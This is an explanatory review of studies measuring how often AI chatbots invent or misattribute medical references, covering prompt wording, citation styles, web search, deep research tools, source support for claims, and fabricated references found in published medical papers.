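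In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested a firmer date limit. They asked four models 144 questions, 24 of them about medicine, and requested a paragraph with five references from memory. In a second version, they added a strict range of publication years, usually about five years long and always ending in 2025. In a third, they asked for a survey of the literature with eight references, grouped by approach. In a fourth, they told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, a rule that some commercial writing assistants have. The fifth version combined all three changes.

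Software compared the resulting 17,443 references with records in Crossref and Semantic Scholar. The table shows the share that the software confidently matched to a real publication.

| Model | Five references | Date range | Eight-reference survey | No claims about training documents | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
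| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The software labelled many of the unmatched references "unresolved" rather than fabricated. But the date range also raised the share it labelled fabricated, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o. These figures are probably too low, because when the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, and could not settle the other 15.

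The references almost always met the date limit, with no more than 2.6% falling outside the range. But a model can meet the limit by writing a suitable year, whether or not the paper exists. Some of the unmatched references may have been real older papers with a false date. A reference with the year wrong by more than one could score at most 0.85 out of 1, which is the cut-off for a match, so even a small additional error would leave it unresolved. False dates alone can't explain the rise in references labelled fabricated, because a correct title and authors would keep the score well above the 0.60 limit for that label.

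Training text contains little or nothing about the newest papers, and search does not fully make up for this. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the rate at which three search-enabled models got individual details right was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited older ones. Most of the recent papers had no citations yet, so this comparison does not separate the effect of newness from that of obscurity.

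Seifi and Seyfi asked only for papers from 2020 or later, which may also have raised the fabrication rates they found.

### General or specialised questions

A specialised question might produce more invented references, because it leaves fewer famous papers to choose from. Linardon and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for two reviews of each of the three mental disorders in their study. The general review covered the disorder's causes, its effects on society and its treatment, while the specialised one covered only digital treatments.

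GPT-4o invented 17% of the references in the general reviews (17 of 102) and 24% in the specialised ones (18 of 74), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The specialised reviews had a higher rate of invented references for binge eating disorder (46%, against 17% in the general reviews) and depression (9% against 3%), but a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%).

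Only the result for binge eating disorder was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and it compares just two answers. If references in the same answer had a correlation of just 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.2. The error rate among references to real papers also showed no consistent pattern. For depression, 76% of the real references in the general review were free of errors, compared with 50% in the specialised one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the figures were 14% in the general review and 54% in the specialised one.

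Older studies also disagree. Naser cites work in economics by Buchanan and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5's references became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised. Linardon and colleagues describe a psychiatry test in which Google's Bard came closer to real references when the question was more specialised. Asked about hallucinations in schizophrenia, it gave ten references, none of them accurate. Asked about using language-processing software to assess suicidal behaviour, it gave five, all with the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. A narrow question may help by supplying more of the words in the right title.

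*Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* compared a basic prompt with a more complex one, such as a clinical scenario, on each of five subjects, including asthma in older adults and blood sugar control in pregnancy. None of the five chatbots that gave references had a significantly different median error score for the two types of prompt.

A regression across all the chatbots found more errors with complex prompts, but it also included a term that reduced this effect with each successive prompt and cancelled it after about six. The regression is therefore weak evidence that a clinical scenario makes references worse.

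Adding context to a question may help, but the evidence is weak. In *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care*, a study in head and neck surgery, ChatGPT invented references in 17.4% of its responses to plain questions and 11.8% of its responses to a structured prompt called SMART. The researchers did not test the difference statistically, because the two prompts produced different kinds of sources. SMART produced more journal articles and fewer institutional websites and guidelines. Chatbots usually cite articles less accurately than those other sources, so the mix does not obviously explain SMART's lower rate.

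### Citation style and identifiers

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven instructions that differed only in the form of citation requested. Three asked for styles common in medicine (NLM, AMA and Vancouver), two for styles more common in other fields (APA and MLA), one for just a PMID, and one for just a DOI.

PubMed's citation-matching tool found a record for 61.4% to 83.3% of the references in the medical styles, but for 44.6% to 50.4% of those in APA or MLA. Jin and colleagues counted every unmatched reference as fabricated, which would mean that citation style greatly affects how often these models invent references.

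The matching tool could have caused some or all of this gap. The medical styles abbreviate journal names much as PubMed does, while APA and MLA normally spell them out, so the tool may have missed more real papers in those two styles. Searching for each title by hand could settle the question.

Chen and colleagues found no such effect when they tested nine open models on computer-science topics. Across eight styles, including AMA, Vancouver, APA and MLA, the error rate for any one part of a reference varied by less than 4 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the models had to put the title, authors, journal, year and DOI into separate labelled fields whatever the style, so the style instruction may have hardly changed what they wrote. Neither study shows that switching to Vancouver style makes a chatbot's references more reliable.

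Asking for a bare PMID has a much clearer effect. Every PMID that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave led to a PubMed record, so neither model fabricated anything by Jin and colleagues' definition. But 96.3% of GPT-4o's matched citations and 85.7% of GPT-5's did not support the claim they accompanied, compared with between about 43% and 56% for the five ordinary styles. In one example, GPT-5 made a claim about emollients (moisturising skin treatments) and gave the PMID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

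PubMed issues PMIDs roughly in order and has tens of millions of records, so almost any number in the range it has used belongs to some paper. A model that fails to reproduce the right PMID can therefore make up a plausible one that still matches a real record. A much smaller share of possible DOIs is in use, and most of the DOIs that the models made up led to no PubMed article.

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, their own small language model, to judge whether each cited paper's title and abstract supported the claim. Med-V1 agreed with expert labels about 75% of the time on the dataset that supplied the questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a few scoring mistakes would not explain a gap of at least 30 points between bare PMIDs and ordinary references.

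### Longer lists and requests for more

Chen and colleagues also asked for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references. For all nine models, the shares of correct titles and of completely correct references were lower in lists of 15 than in lists of 5. For Mistral-Small-24B, the share of correct titles fell from 52.7% to 34.1%. Its lists of 5 averaged about 2.6 correct titles and its lists of 15 about 5.1, so the ten extra references added about 2.5 correct titles and 7.5 wrong ones.

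The first two references in a list were the most reliable. Errors rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. This fits the idea that models start with the papers they recall best. However, a wrong title in this test did not always mean the paper was invented.

Asking for more references doesn't always lower the share that are real. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched real papers rose from 38.1% to 47.5% when the request changed from five references to an eight-reference survey. GPT-4o's share barely changed, and the two smaller models' shares fell. A model that recalls many papers on a topic may fill a longer list without inventing more. But the survey request also required models to group the literature by approach, so the longer list may not explain Claude Sonnet's improvement.

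Users can also get a longer list by asking for more references. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, librarians asked each chatbot for peer-reviewed articles on "teach-back", in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words before leaving hospital. They then asked three times for "additional" articles. The table shows the share of invented references in each round in August 2024, with the counts in brackets.

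| Chatbot | First request | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 87% (20 of 23) | 76% (19 of 25) | 79% (22 of 28) | 84% (21 of 25) |
| Claude | 47% (7 of 15) | 33% (6 of 18) | 50% (8 of 16) | 39% (7 of 18) |
| Copilot | 0% (0 of 30) | 51% (18 of 35) | 44% (11 of 25) | 50% (15 of 30) |
| Gemini | 16% (3 of 19) | 48% (14 of 29) | 74% (20 of 27) | 69% (20 of 29) |
| Perplexity | 0% (0 of 33) | 4% (2 of 55) | 0% (0 of 37) | 3% (1 of 39) |

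On this question, each tool's rate was generally consistent from round to round for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity but not for Copilot or Gemini, although the librarians judged it to be so for every tool. None of the seven librarians who used Copilot received an invented reference until they asked for more references. Copilot may have searched the web only for its first answer, but the study did not record whether it did.

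The counts probably understate how much worse the later rounds were, because chatbots asked for more articles often repeated real ones but seldom repeated invented ones. The invented share would therefore be higher among references the user had not already seen. The samples are small and come from old models answering one question, so they show that a follow-up request can sharply raise the rate, but not how often this happens with current chatbots.

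### Warnings and permission to decline

Many prompts already warn against errors, and chatbots still invent references. Seifi and Seyfi told their three models to avoid fabrication, and 28.3% of the references were invented. They didn't test a prompt without the warning, so we can't tell whether it reduced the rate. The prompts in *Reference Hallucination Score* told every chatbot to search PubMed and double-check the list for accuracy, yet ChatGPT 3.5 gave 82 wrong titles in 100 references.

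A warning may also conflict with a minimum number of references, as in Naser's prompt, which asked for at least eight. A model that could confidently recall only three papers would have to list fewer than eight or cite some it was unsure of.

The librarians' study allows a rough comparison because its two questions were worded differently. The second, on low-bacteria diets for patients with weakened immune systems, asked for "real" articles in APA format, while the question on teach-back did not. The share of invented references differed significantly between the two, and the librarians suggested that the added words might have helped.

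The results for individual chatbots give little support to the idea that asking for "real" references reduces invention. Subtracting the teach-back counts from the combined totals shows that the invented share fell on the second question for ChatGPT (from 81% to 57%) and Claude (from 42% to 13%), but rose for Copilot (from 37% to 49%), Gemini (from 55% to 82%) and Perplexity (from 2% to 4%). The topic changed along with the wording, so even the decreases may have had nothing to do with the word "real".

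Zhao and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of wording when they instructed models not to claim access to training documents. The instruction did not make references more reliable in any of the four models, and slightly fewer references matched real papers. However, it only addressed claims about training and did not tell the models to avoid inventing sources.

Models can follow the simpler instruction to give no references. Naser told the ten models to explain topics without citing any papers, and found no references in 3,030 answers. He concluded that asking for citations causes the fabrication, but his prompt banned references, so this control can't show what models do when nobody mentions them. In the surgical study by Sidhu and colleagues, four of the nine chatbots left references out by default.

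Giving a model permission to decline is more promising than a warning alone, because the model then has an acceptable alternative to guessing. Seifi and Seyfi call for tests of prompts that encourage models to express uncertainty or abstain. A fair test would ask the same model the same medical questions with and without that permission, and would not require a minimum number of references. It would count both the invented references avoided and the real ones lost.

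## Does searching the web or a medical database solve the problem?

Search prevents most invented references but leaves other errors. In two large tests published in 2026, researchers could trace more than 99% of the papers that search-enabled tools cited when answering medical questions. But the details of a reference may still be wrong, the search may miss important studies, and a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for.

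### How a search-enabled chatbot attaches references

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether a blood thinner prevents strokes in patients over 80. The model either answers from memory or writes a search query, which software sends to a web search engine or a database such as PubMed. The search returns titles, web addresses and short extracts, and the software opens some of the pages.

Several full papers may be too much text for the model, so the software usually selects passages. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common method. The software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the text the model receives before answering.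 This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

In the safest design, each passage the search returns has a label. The model cites a passage by writing only its label, and software replaces the label with the title and link saved from the search. The model can choose the wrong label, but it can't invent a paper. In other designs, the model writes out the whole reference itself, as it would from memory. The right details are in the text it has read, but it can still copy them wrongly or fill a gap with a guess.

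A chatbot with search available may also answer without using it, giving references from memory. When Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for sources in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, their standard prompt did not trigger a search, so they had to tell it explicitly to use Bing. Answering from memory may partly explain why ChatGPT-5 invented 7% of its references in the orthopaedic study by Bernstein and colleagues, who did not record when it searched.

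Even when the search finds a paper, the model can also add wrong details from its training to the reference. *ReportBench (2025)* describes a report in which OpenAI's Deep Research correctly summarised a computer-science paper but wrongly credited it to a researcher called Kulkarni. Kulkarni had published on the same subject, so the model may have added the name from its training.

Chatbots are particularly bad at supplying identifiers. *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature (2026)* tested free versions of several chatbots by asking them for the details of articles from four journals. Gemini gave the right PMID for none of 100 articles from the *BMJ* and for 4 of 100 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. PubMed shows the PMID of each article it lists, so Gemini probably wasn't looking the articles up there.

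A search can also find a poor source. In Sidhu and colleagues' surgical study, three clinicians rated the quality of the sources from 1 to 5. When asked for references, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Perplexity Search invented none, and their sources scored between 3.7 and 3.9. Grok 3 and the two DeepSeek chatbots invented the most, but their real sources scored higher, at about 4.3 or 4.4. One possible reason is that a model answering without a search mostly cites prominent sources, while a web search also turns up commercial health sites. However, ChatGPT-5 Think invented no references, and its sources scored 4.5.

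### The same chatbots with and without search

In 2025, Pastucha and colleagues tested the effect of search on references in ear, nose and throat medicine by running ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it. They also ran an older version of each chatbot. On each of three days, they asked for bibliographic data only and started a new conversation for every request. They checked all 1,947 references against PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

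A reference counted as accurate if it was complete and correct, even without a DOI. ChatGPT-4.1 with search did best, with 51% of its references accurate, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with search at 41%. The four versions without search did worse.

The other 49% of references from ChatGPT-4.1 with search were faulty, but more than half of them must have pointed to real papers, because no version of ChatGPT invented more than 22% of its references on any day. Gemini invented 0% to 26% of its references, depending on the version and the day.

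Some references were correct except for the DOI, an error that was more common with ChatGPT. Often only the last digit was wrong, but the altered DOI led to a different paper. Other references left out details, listed the authors in the wrong order or named an organisation instead of its members. Some included people who had not worked on the paper. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that these people had often written other works mentioned on the same page, and they suspect that some wrong DOIs came from neighbouring papers in a table of contents. If so, search can introduce errors, because the model may copy details from the wrong paper when a page lists many.

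The chatbots sometimes added web links, which the researchers ignored because they had asked for references. A link copied from a search result may work even if the DOI beside it is wrong, so some readers could have reached the right paper anyway.

The answers also changed from day to day. Pastucha and colleagues checked whether chatbots correctly cited the guideline that had inspired each topic's question. ChatGPT-4.1 with search did so 58.7% of the time, significantly more often than any other version. But no version of ChatGPT cited the guideline on all three days for more than 20% of topics, and no version of Gemini did so for more than 16%. If results on different days were independent, a 58.7% success rate would produce three successes for about 20% of topics (0.587³). Finding the right guideline one day therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the same chatbot will find it the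 next day.

### Six tools in the hands of librarians

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* appeared in October 2026, but 13 librarians ran the test in August and September 2024, mostly with free versions. The rates therefore describe products that their makers have since updated. Four to eight librarians asked each tool the questions about teach-back and low-bacteria diets.

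The table combines both subjects and all the follow-up requests. The consistency score is the percentage of librarians who received a given real citation from that tool, averaged across all the real citations it gave.

| Tool | Invented, all citations | Invented, each citation counted once | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% (125 of 177) | 81% (125 of 154) | 21 |
| Gemini | 63% (97 of 153) | 72% (63 of 88) | 24 |
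| Copilot | 42% (84 of 202) | 73% (72 of 99) | 32 |
| Claude | 27% (37 of 138) | 40% (31 of 78) | 50 |
| Perplexity | 3% (10 of 334) | 7% (3 of 46) | 63 |
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 0% | 87 |

Perplexity searches the web by design, and OpenEvidence draws on medical literature. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it can't be attributed to search alone because the librarians did not record whether the other tools searched.

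Copilot's share of invented citations is much higher when each distinct citation is counted only once, because many librarians received the same real papers but different invented ones. ChatGPT's consistency score was close to 17, the lowest possible, which a citation gets when only one of the six librarians receives it. Two colleagues who asked ChatGPT the same question would have seen almost entirely different real papers.

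The librarians also ran one simple PubMed search on each subject. The two searches found 134 papers, of which 41 were relevant. Perplexity supplied 42 relevant papers, but only after 44 prompts. Readers had to check about three PubMed results for every relevant paper, compared with about one for Perplexity. However, 31 of PubMed's relevant papers appeared in none of the chatbots' answers. A database search also gives the same list to everyone who runs it on the same day, which systematic reviewers need so that others can repeat their work.

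### Specialist medical search tools

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough check of OpenEvidence's references, in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They could not confirm that any were invented, but found attribution errors in three abstracts.

Even with no invented references in 150 answers, the true share of answers that contain one could be as high as about 2%. That would be far below the rates in most tests where chatbots answered from memory alone.

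*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, reports that OpenEvidence avoided inventing citations, as it did in the hypospadias study. The review also found that the service performed well on questions that guidelines answer clearly, but its accuracy varied on complex clinical cases.

The company's claims are harder to check. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, says its model trained only on material the company may legally use, beginning with US government sources and later including licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *OpenEvidence*, an article about the service, treats this claim as unconfirmed. The reference counts don't depend on it, because anyone can look up the cited papers.

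A chatbot can cite real papers and still give bad advice. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that OpenEvidence gave better answers than leading general models, partly because it supplies references. But Selanikio said that following every recommendation for every patient would waste a lot of resources, and called for more independent evaluations. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the papers OpenEvidence cited supported its clinical statements.

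### Current chatbots and the studies they miss

General chatbots with search have also improved. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*). They took 20 questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that systematically collects and assesses medical studies. They worded each question as a patient, a clinician and a researcher would, and put each version to each chatbot four times, which gave 720 answers.

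About 3% of the citations had an error in a detail such as the volume number. Liu and colleagues could not trace 23 citations, all of them from Claude. These made up less than 1% of Claude's citations, since its answers also cited nearly 3,000 traceable studies, counting repeats.

That is much better than the 51% accuracy in the ear, nose and throat study, but the tasks differed. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a particular citation format, so a chatbot could identify a trial by its name and a link, which left few details to get wrong. They also accepted any citation that clearly pointed to one study.

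The chatbots' lists of studies were much less complete than the Cochrane reviewers'. The table shows the average number of studies in each answer and the share of the review's included studies that the answer contained. The last column compares two answers to the same prompt. It is the number of Cochrane-included studies found in both answers divided by the number found in either, so 1 means that both answers contained the same Cochrane-included studies.

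| Chatbot | Studies per answer | Cochrane studies found | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17% | 0.56 |

Gemini scored low largely because its lists were short. The reviews included 22 studies each on average, so a list of four could contain at most about 18% of a typical review's studies. Of the studies Gemini listed, 69% were in the Cochrane review, a higher share than for either of the other chatbots.

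Answers contained slightly more of the Cochrane studies when users described themselves as researchers (43% on average) than as clinicians (39%) or patients (36%).

The missing studies tended to be smaller. Studies that appeared in at least one answer had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those that never appeared. After Liu and colleagues accounted for publication year, citations per year and free access, each doubling of a study's size raised its odds of appearing by 50%. Citations per year had no significant effect after adjustment. This differs from the memory-only tests, in which models recalled highly cited papers best, and suggests that search changes which papers a chatbot misses.

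Favouring large trials is often sensible, because they give more precise results. But a chatbot that leaves out small trials may leave out most of the evidence on a rare disease, and the reader can't tell from the list that anything is missing.

Even these scores may be too high. Liu and colleagues told the chatbots not to use systematic reviews, but a chatbot with web search could still have opened the Cochrane review, or an earlier edition of it, and copied studies from its list. A chatbot asked about a subject that nobody has reviewed would have no such list to copy.

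### Deep research modes

Several companies offer a "deep research" mode, in which a model searches many times, reads the results and writes a long report with links. More searching does not necessarily lead to fewer invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested ten search-enabled systems on general research questions by trying to open every web address in their answers. The researchers counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it.

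By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system. The combined rate was 10.7% for two deep research products and 4.8% for eight chatbots with ordinary search. Almost all of that difference comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had the highest rate and supplied 73% of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's deep research product invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary chatbots. The choice of product therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses deep research or ordinary search.

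The archive has no copy of some real pages, so these would count as invented if they later disappeared. An invented web address also does not always mean an invented paper, because a model can name a real article and get its link wrong.

A second test covered 32 fields and three models with ordinary search, and medicine was one of the weaker subjects. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the broken addresses were probably for real pages that had moved or been taken down.

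Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave the same three models a tool that checks whether an address works, and let them correct their answers, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept giving addresses it had already flagged. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits or required a subscription, and it cannot check whether a working page contains the evidence the answer cites it for.

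### Do the cited sources support the claims?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Search mostly addresses the first, so some critics suspect that it merely replaces invented references with real ones that don't support the claim.

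*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether the sources chatbots cite support their medical statements. It introduced a system called SourceCheckup and used it to check seven models on 800 questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

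The 2024 version of the study tested five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a different web page. A third of the pages came from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, a third from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a third from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Each model gave a short answer with a list of sources.

GPT-4 split every answer into statements. For example, a sentence about what share of men and women with a genetic iron disorder become ill became two statements, one for each sex. Software downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared each statement with each page. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it, even if the answer cited that page for something else.

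Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4's reliability as a judge by having three doctors independently assess 284 pairs of statements and sources. On average, two doctors agreed with each other on 85% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with an individual doctor about as often, so it seems to have judged whether sources supported statements about as consistently as another doctor would. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88% of the pairs, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the agreement between two doctors, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's opinion. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with search that the judging system had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 of them were unsupported.

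The table shows the main results. Wu and colleagues collected the answers in January 2024, and only one of the five versions could search.

| Model | Addresses that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported | Working pages that supported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99% | 69% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4, memory only | 69% | 42% | 23% | 44% |
| Claude 2.1, memory only | 62% | 25% | 14% | 65% |
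| Mistral Medium, memory only | 54% | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| Gemini Pro, memory only | 41% | 14% | 8% | 68% |

Search reduced both dead links and irrelevant pages, rather than replacing one with the other. Of every 100 web addresses that GPT-4 gave from memory, about 31 did not work, 30 led to a page that supported nothing in the answer, and 39 led to a page that supported at least one statement. With search, about 1 did not work, 4 led to a page that supported nothing, and 95 led to a page that supported at least one statement.

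GPT-4 with search still made statements that none of its sources backed, partly because more than 20% of its answers gave no sources at all, although the prompt asked for them. If those answers were about as long as the others, they would account for roughly two thirds of the unsupported statements, and about 87% of the statements in the answers with sources would have had support. This rough estimate suggests that missing sources lowered the score more than misleading ones did.

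Some answers made claims that their cited sources did not support, and some of these errors could matter to a patient. *Stanford HAI's Generating Medical Errors (2024)*, a summary of the research, describes an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Another answer said that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded that the evidence did not support this.

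The kind of question also made a large difference. When GPT-4 used search, its cited pages fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. A single page often fully answers a Mayo Clinic question, while a patient's own question may combine several problems or rest on a mistaken assumption. SourceCheckup tests only whether the cited pages support a statement, so an unsupported statement may still be true.

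### Later tests of support

Jin and colleagues found lower support. According to their Med-V1 checker, about half of the real papers that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited in ordinary citation styles did not back the claim. The models were probably working from memory, because their DOIs failed more often than DOIs copied from search results would have. The test therefore shows how poor support can be without search, but it doesn't show how search affects support.

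GPT-5 also made far more claims than GPT-4o. Its answers with Vancouver-style references averaged about 36 claims, of which only about 8 were supported by a real paper. Human experts made about 10 claims when answering the same questions, so a long, heavily referenced chatbot answer can contain less supported information than a person's short one.

Med-V1 is strict, though, because it reads only a paper's title and abstract. When Jin and colleagues ran it on about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, it found full or partial support for just 54%. It probably missed many good citations whose evidence appeared only in the full text. The guidelines and the chatbot answers covered different subjects, but the 54% figure for guidelines written by people makes the chatbots' results look less unusual.

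Guideline authors make this kind of mistake. Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the guideline citations as contradicting their source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32 as errors. More than half of the 32 were about how well a treatment works.

The most direct recent test of whether the pages a chatbot finds by searching support its claims covers general topics, not medicine. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in a deep research system on 130 questions, using a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

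Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, including searches, two of the models could make. With a limit of two calls, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Claude, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too much to read.

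The scoring may exaggerate that decline. When a passage ended with a citation, the software also applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had none. A longer report with fewer citations per sentence would score worse even if each link supported the sentence beside it. The relevance check also read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support check did the same, it would have missed evidence further down.

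Deep research products also differ in how accurately they cite sources. In *DeepResearch Bench (2025)*, Perplexity's deep research mode was more accurate than Google's or OpenAI's, but Google's reports had by far the largest number of accurate citations, about 111 each. A long report can therefore contain many accurate citations and still have a higher proportion of inaccurate ones than a shorter report.

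## What does this mean for clinicians, and how can they check a reference?

Doctors increasingly use AI tools to keep up with research, and a false reference can affect care if they trust an answer without opening its sources. There is little evidence on how often they do this, and most of it comes from doctors' own accounts.

### Do clinicians check the sources?

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026 for its *Physician AI sentiment report* (2026). According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 81% used AI in their work, and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

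Reports seem to disagree on how often clinicians check AI output. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians say they verify it, mostly by searching databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by following the links. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Gizmodo's *Your doctor is most likely consulting this free AI chatbot, report says* relays NBC News interviews with doctors about OpenEvidence, which about 65% of US doctors reportedly used in one month. Most of the doctors interviewed said they open the cited sources only when an answer surprises them.

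Both accounts could be true, because a doctor who opens a source now and then can honestly say they verify AI output. But someone who checks only surprising answers will miss a false reference that supports what they already believed. This gap matters less with OpenEvidence, which rarely if ever invents papers, than with a general chatbot that answers from memory.

An experiment in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* tested whether doctors can spot false research by reading it. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*. Twenty emergency medicine and trauma surgery doctors at four German hospitals each read four abstracts that GPT-5 wrote in Thinking mode. Half made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

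The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). Yesil concludes that they fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. That slightly overstates the result, since the gap was 20 percentage points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap. The likelihood ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.85), and a ratio of 1 would mean that the doctors could not tell the two kinds apart.

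They also gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They were more willing to act on an abstract when it seemed more accurate, precise and well structured.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 AI-written abstracts were false, and doctors acted on the same shares of accurate and false abstracts as in the experiment. They would act on about 736 accurate abstracts and 29 false ones. About 4% of the abstracts they acted on would be false, compared with 5% of those they read, so careful reading alone would remove little of the risk.

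The experiment tested false claims rather than false references, and it recorded only what doctors said they would do. But false claims and false references can occur together. In the 2023 migraine study, GPT-3.5 convincingly summarized the results of a famotidine trial that never took place.

None of these surveys and experiments followed patients, so they can't show how often a false reference changes treatment or injures someone. In *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, Fiorillo (2026) describes how invented studies could distort a systematic review and then a guideline, but presents this as a risk rather than something that has happened to particular patients.

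### Invented references in published papers

Doctors who never ask a chatbot for sources can still come across invented references, because some appear in journals. In May 2026, Topaz and colleagues published an audit of medical papers as a research letter in *The Lancet*. They examined 2,471,758 papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the papers contained about 125.6 million references, and the audit covered the 97.1 million with a PMID (a PubMed ID number).

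Software compared the details of each of these references with the record its identifier led to. It then filtered the mismatches and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining titles. It found 4,046 references in 2,810 papers with titles that matched no publication, or about one in every 24,000 references checked.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The headline figure of a 12-fold rise counts invented references instead of papers. These rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

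The rise may be even steeper. The system's precision of 91% suggests that about 9% of the 4,046 were false alarms. If these were spread evenly over the papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period, which is more than a third of the 2023 rate but a tiny part of the latest one.

Review articles, which many doctors read in place of the original studies, had more invented references than other papers (16.7 per 10,000 papers compared with 10.6). Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which may explain some or all of the difference.

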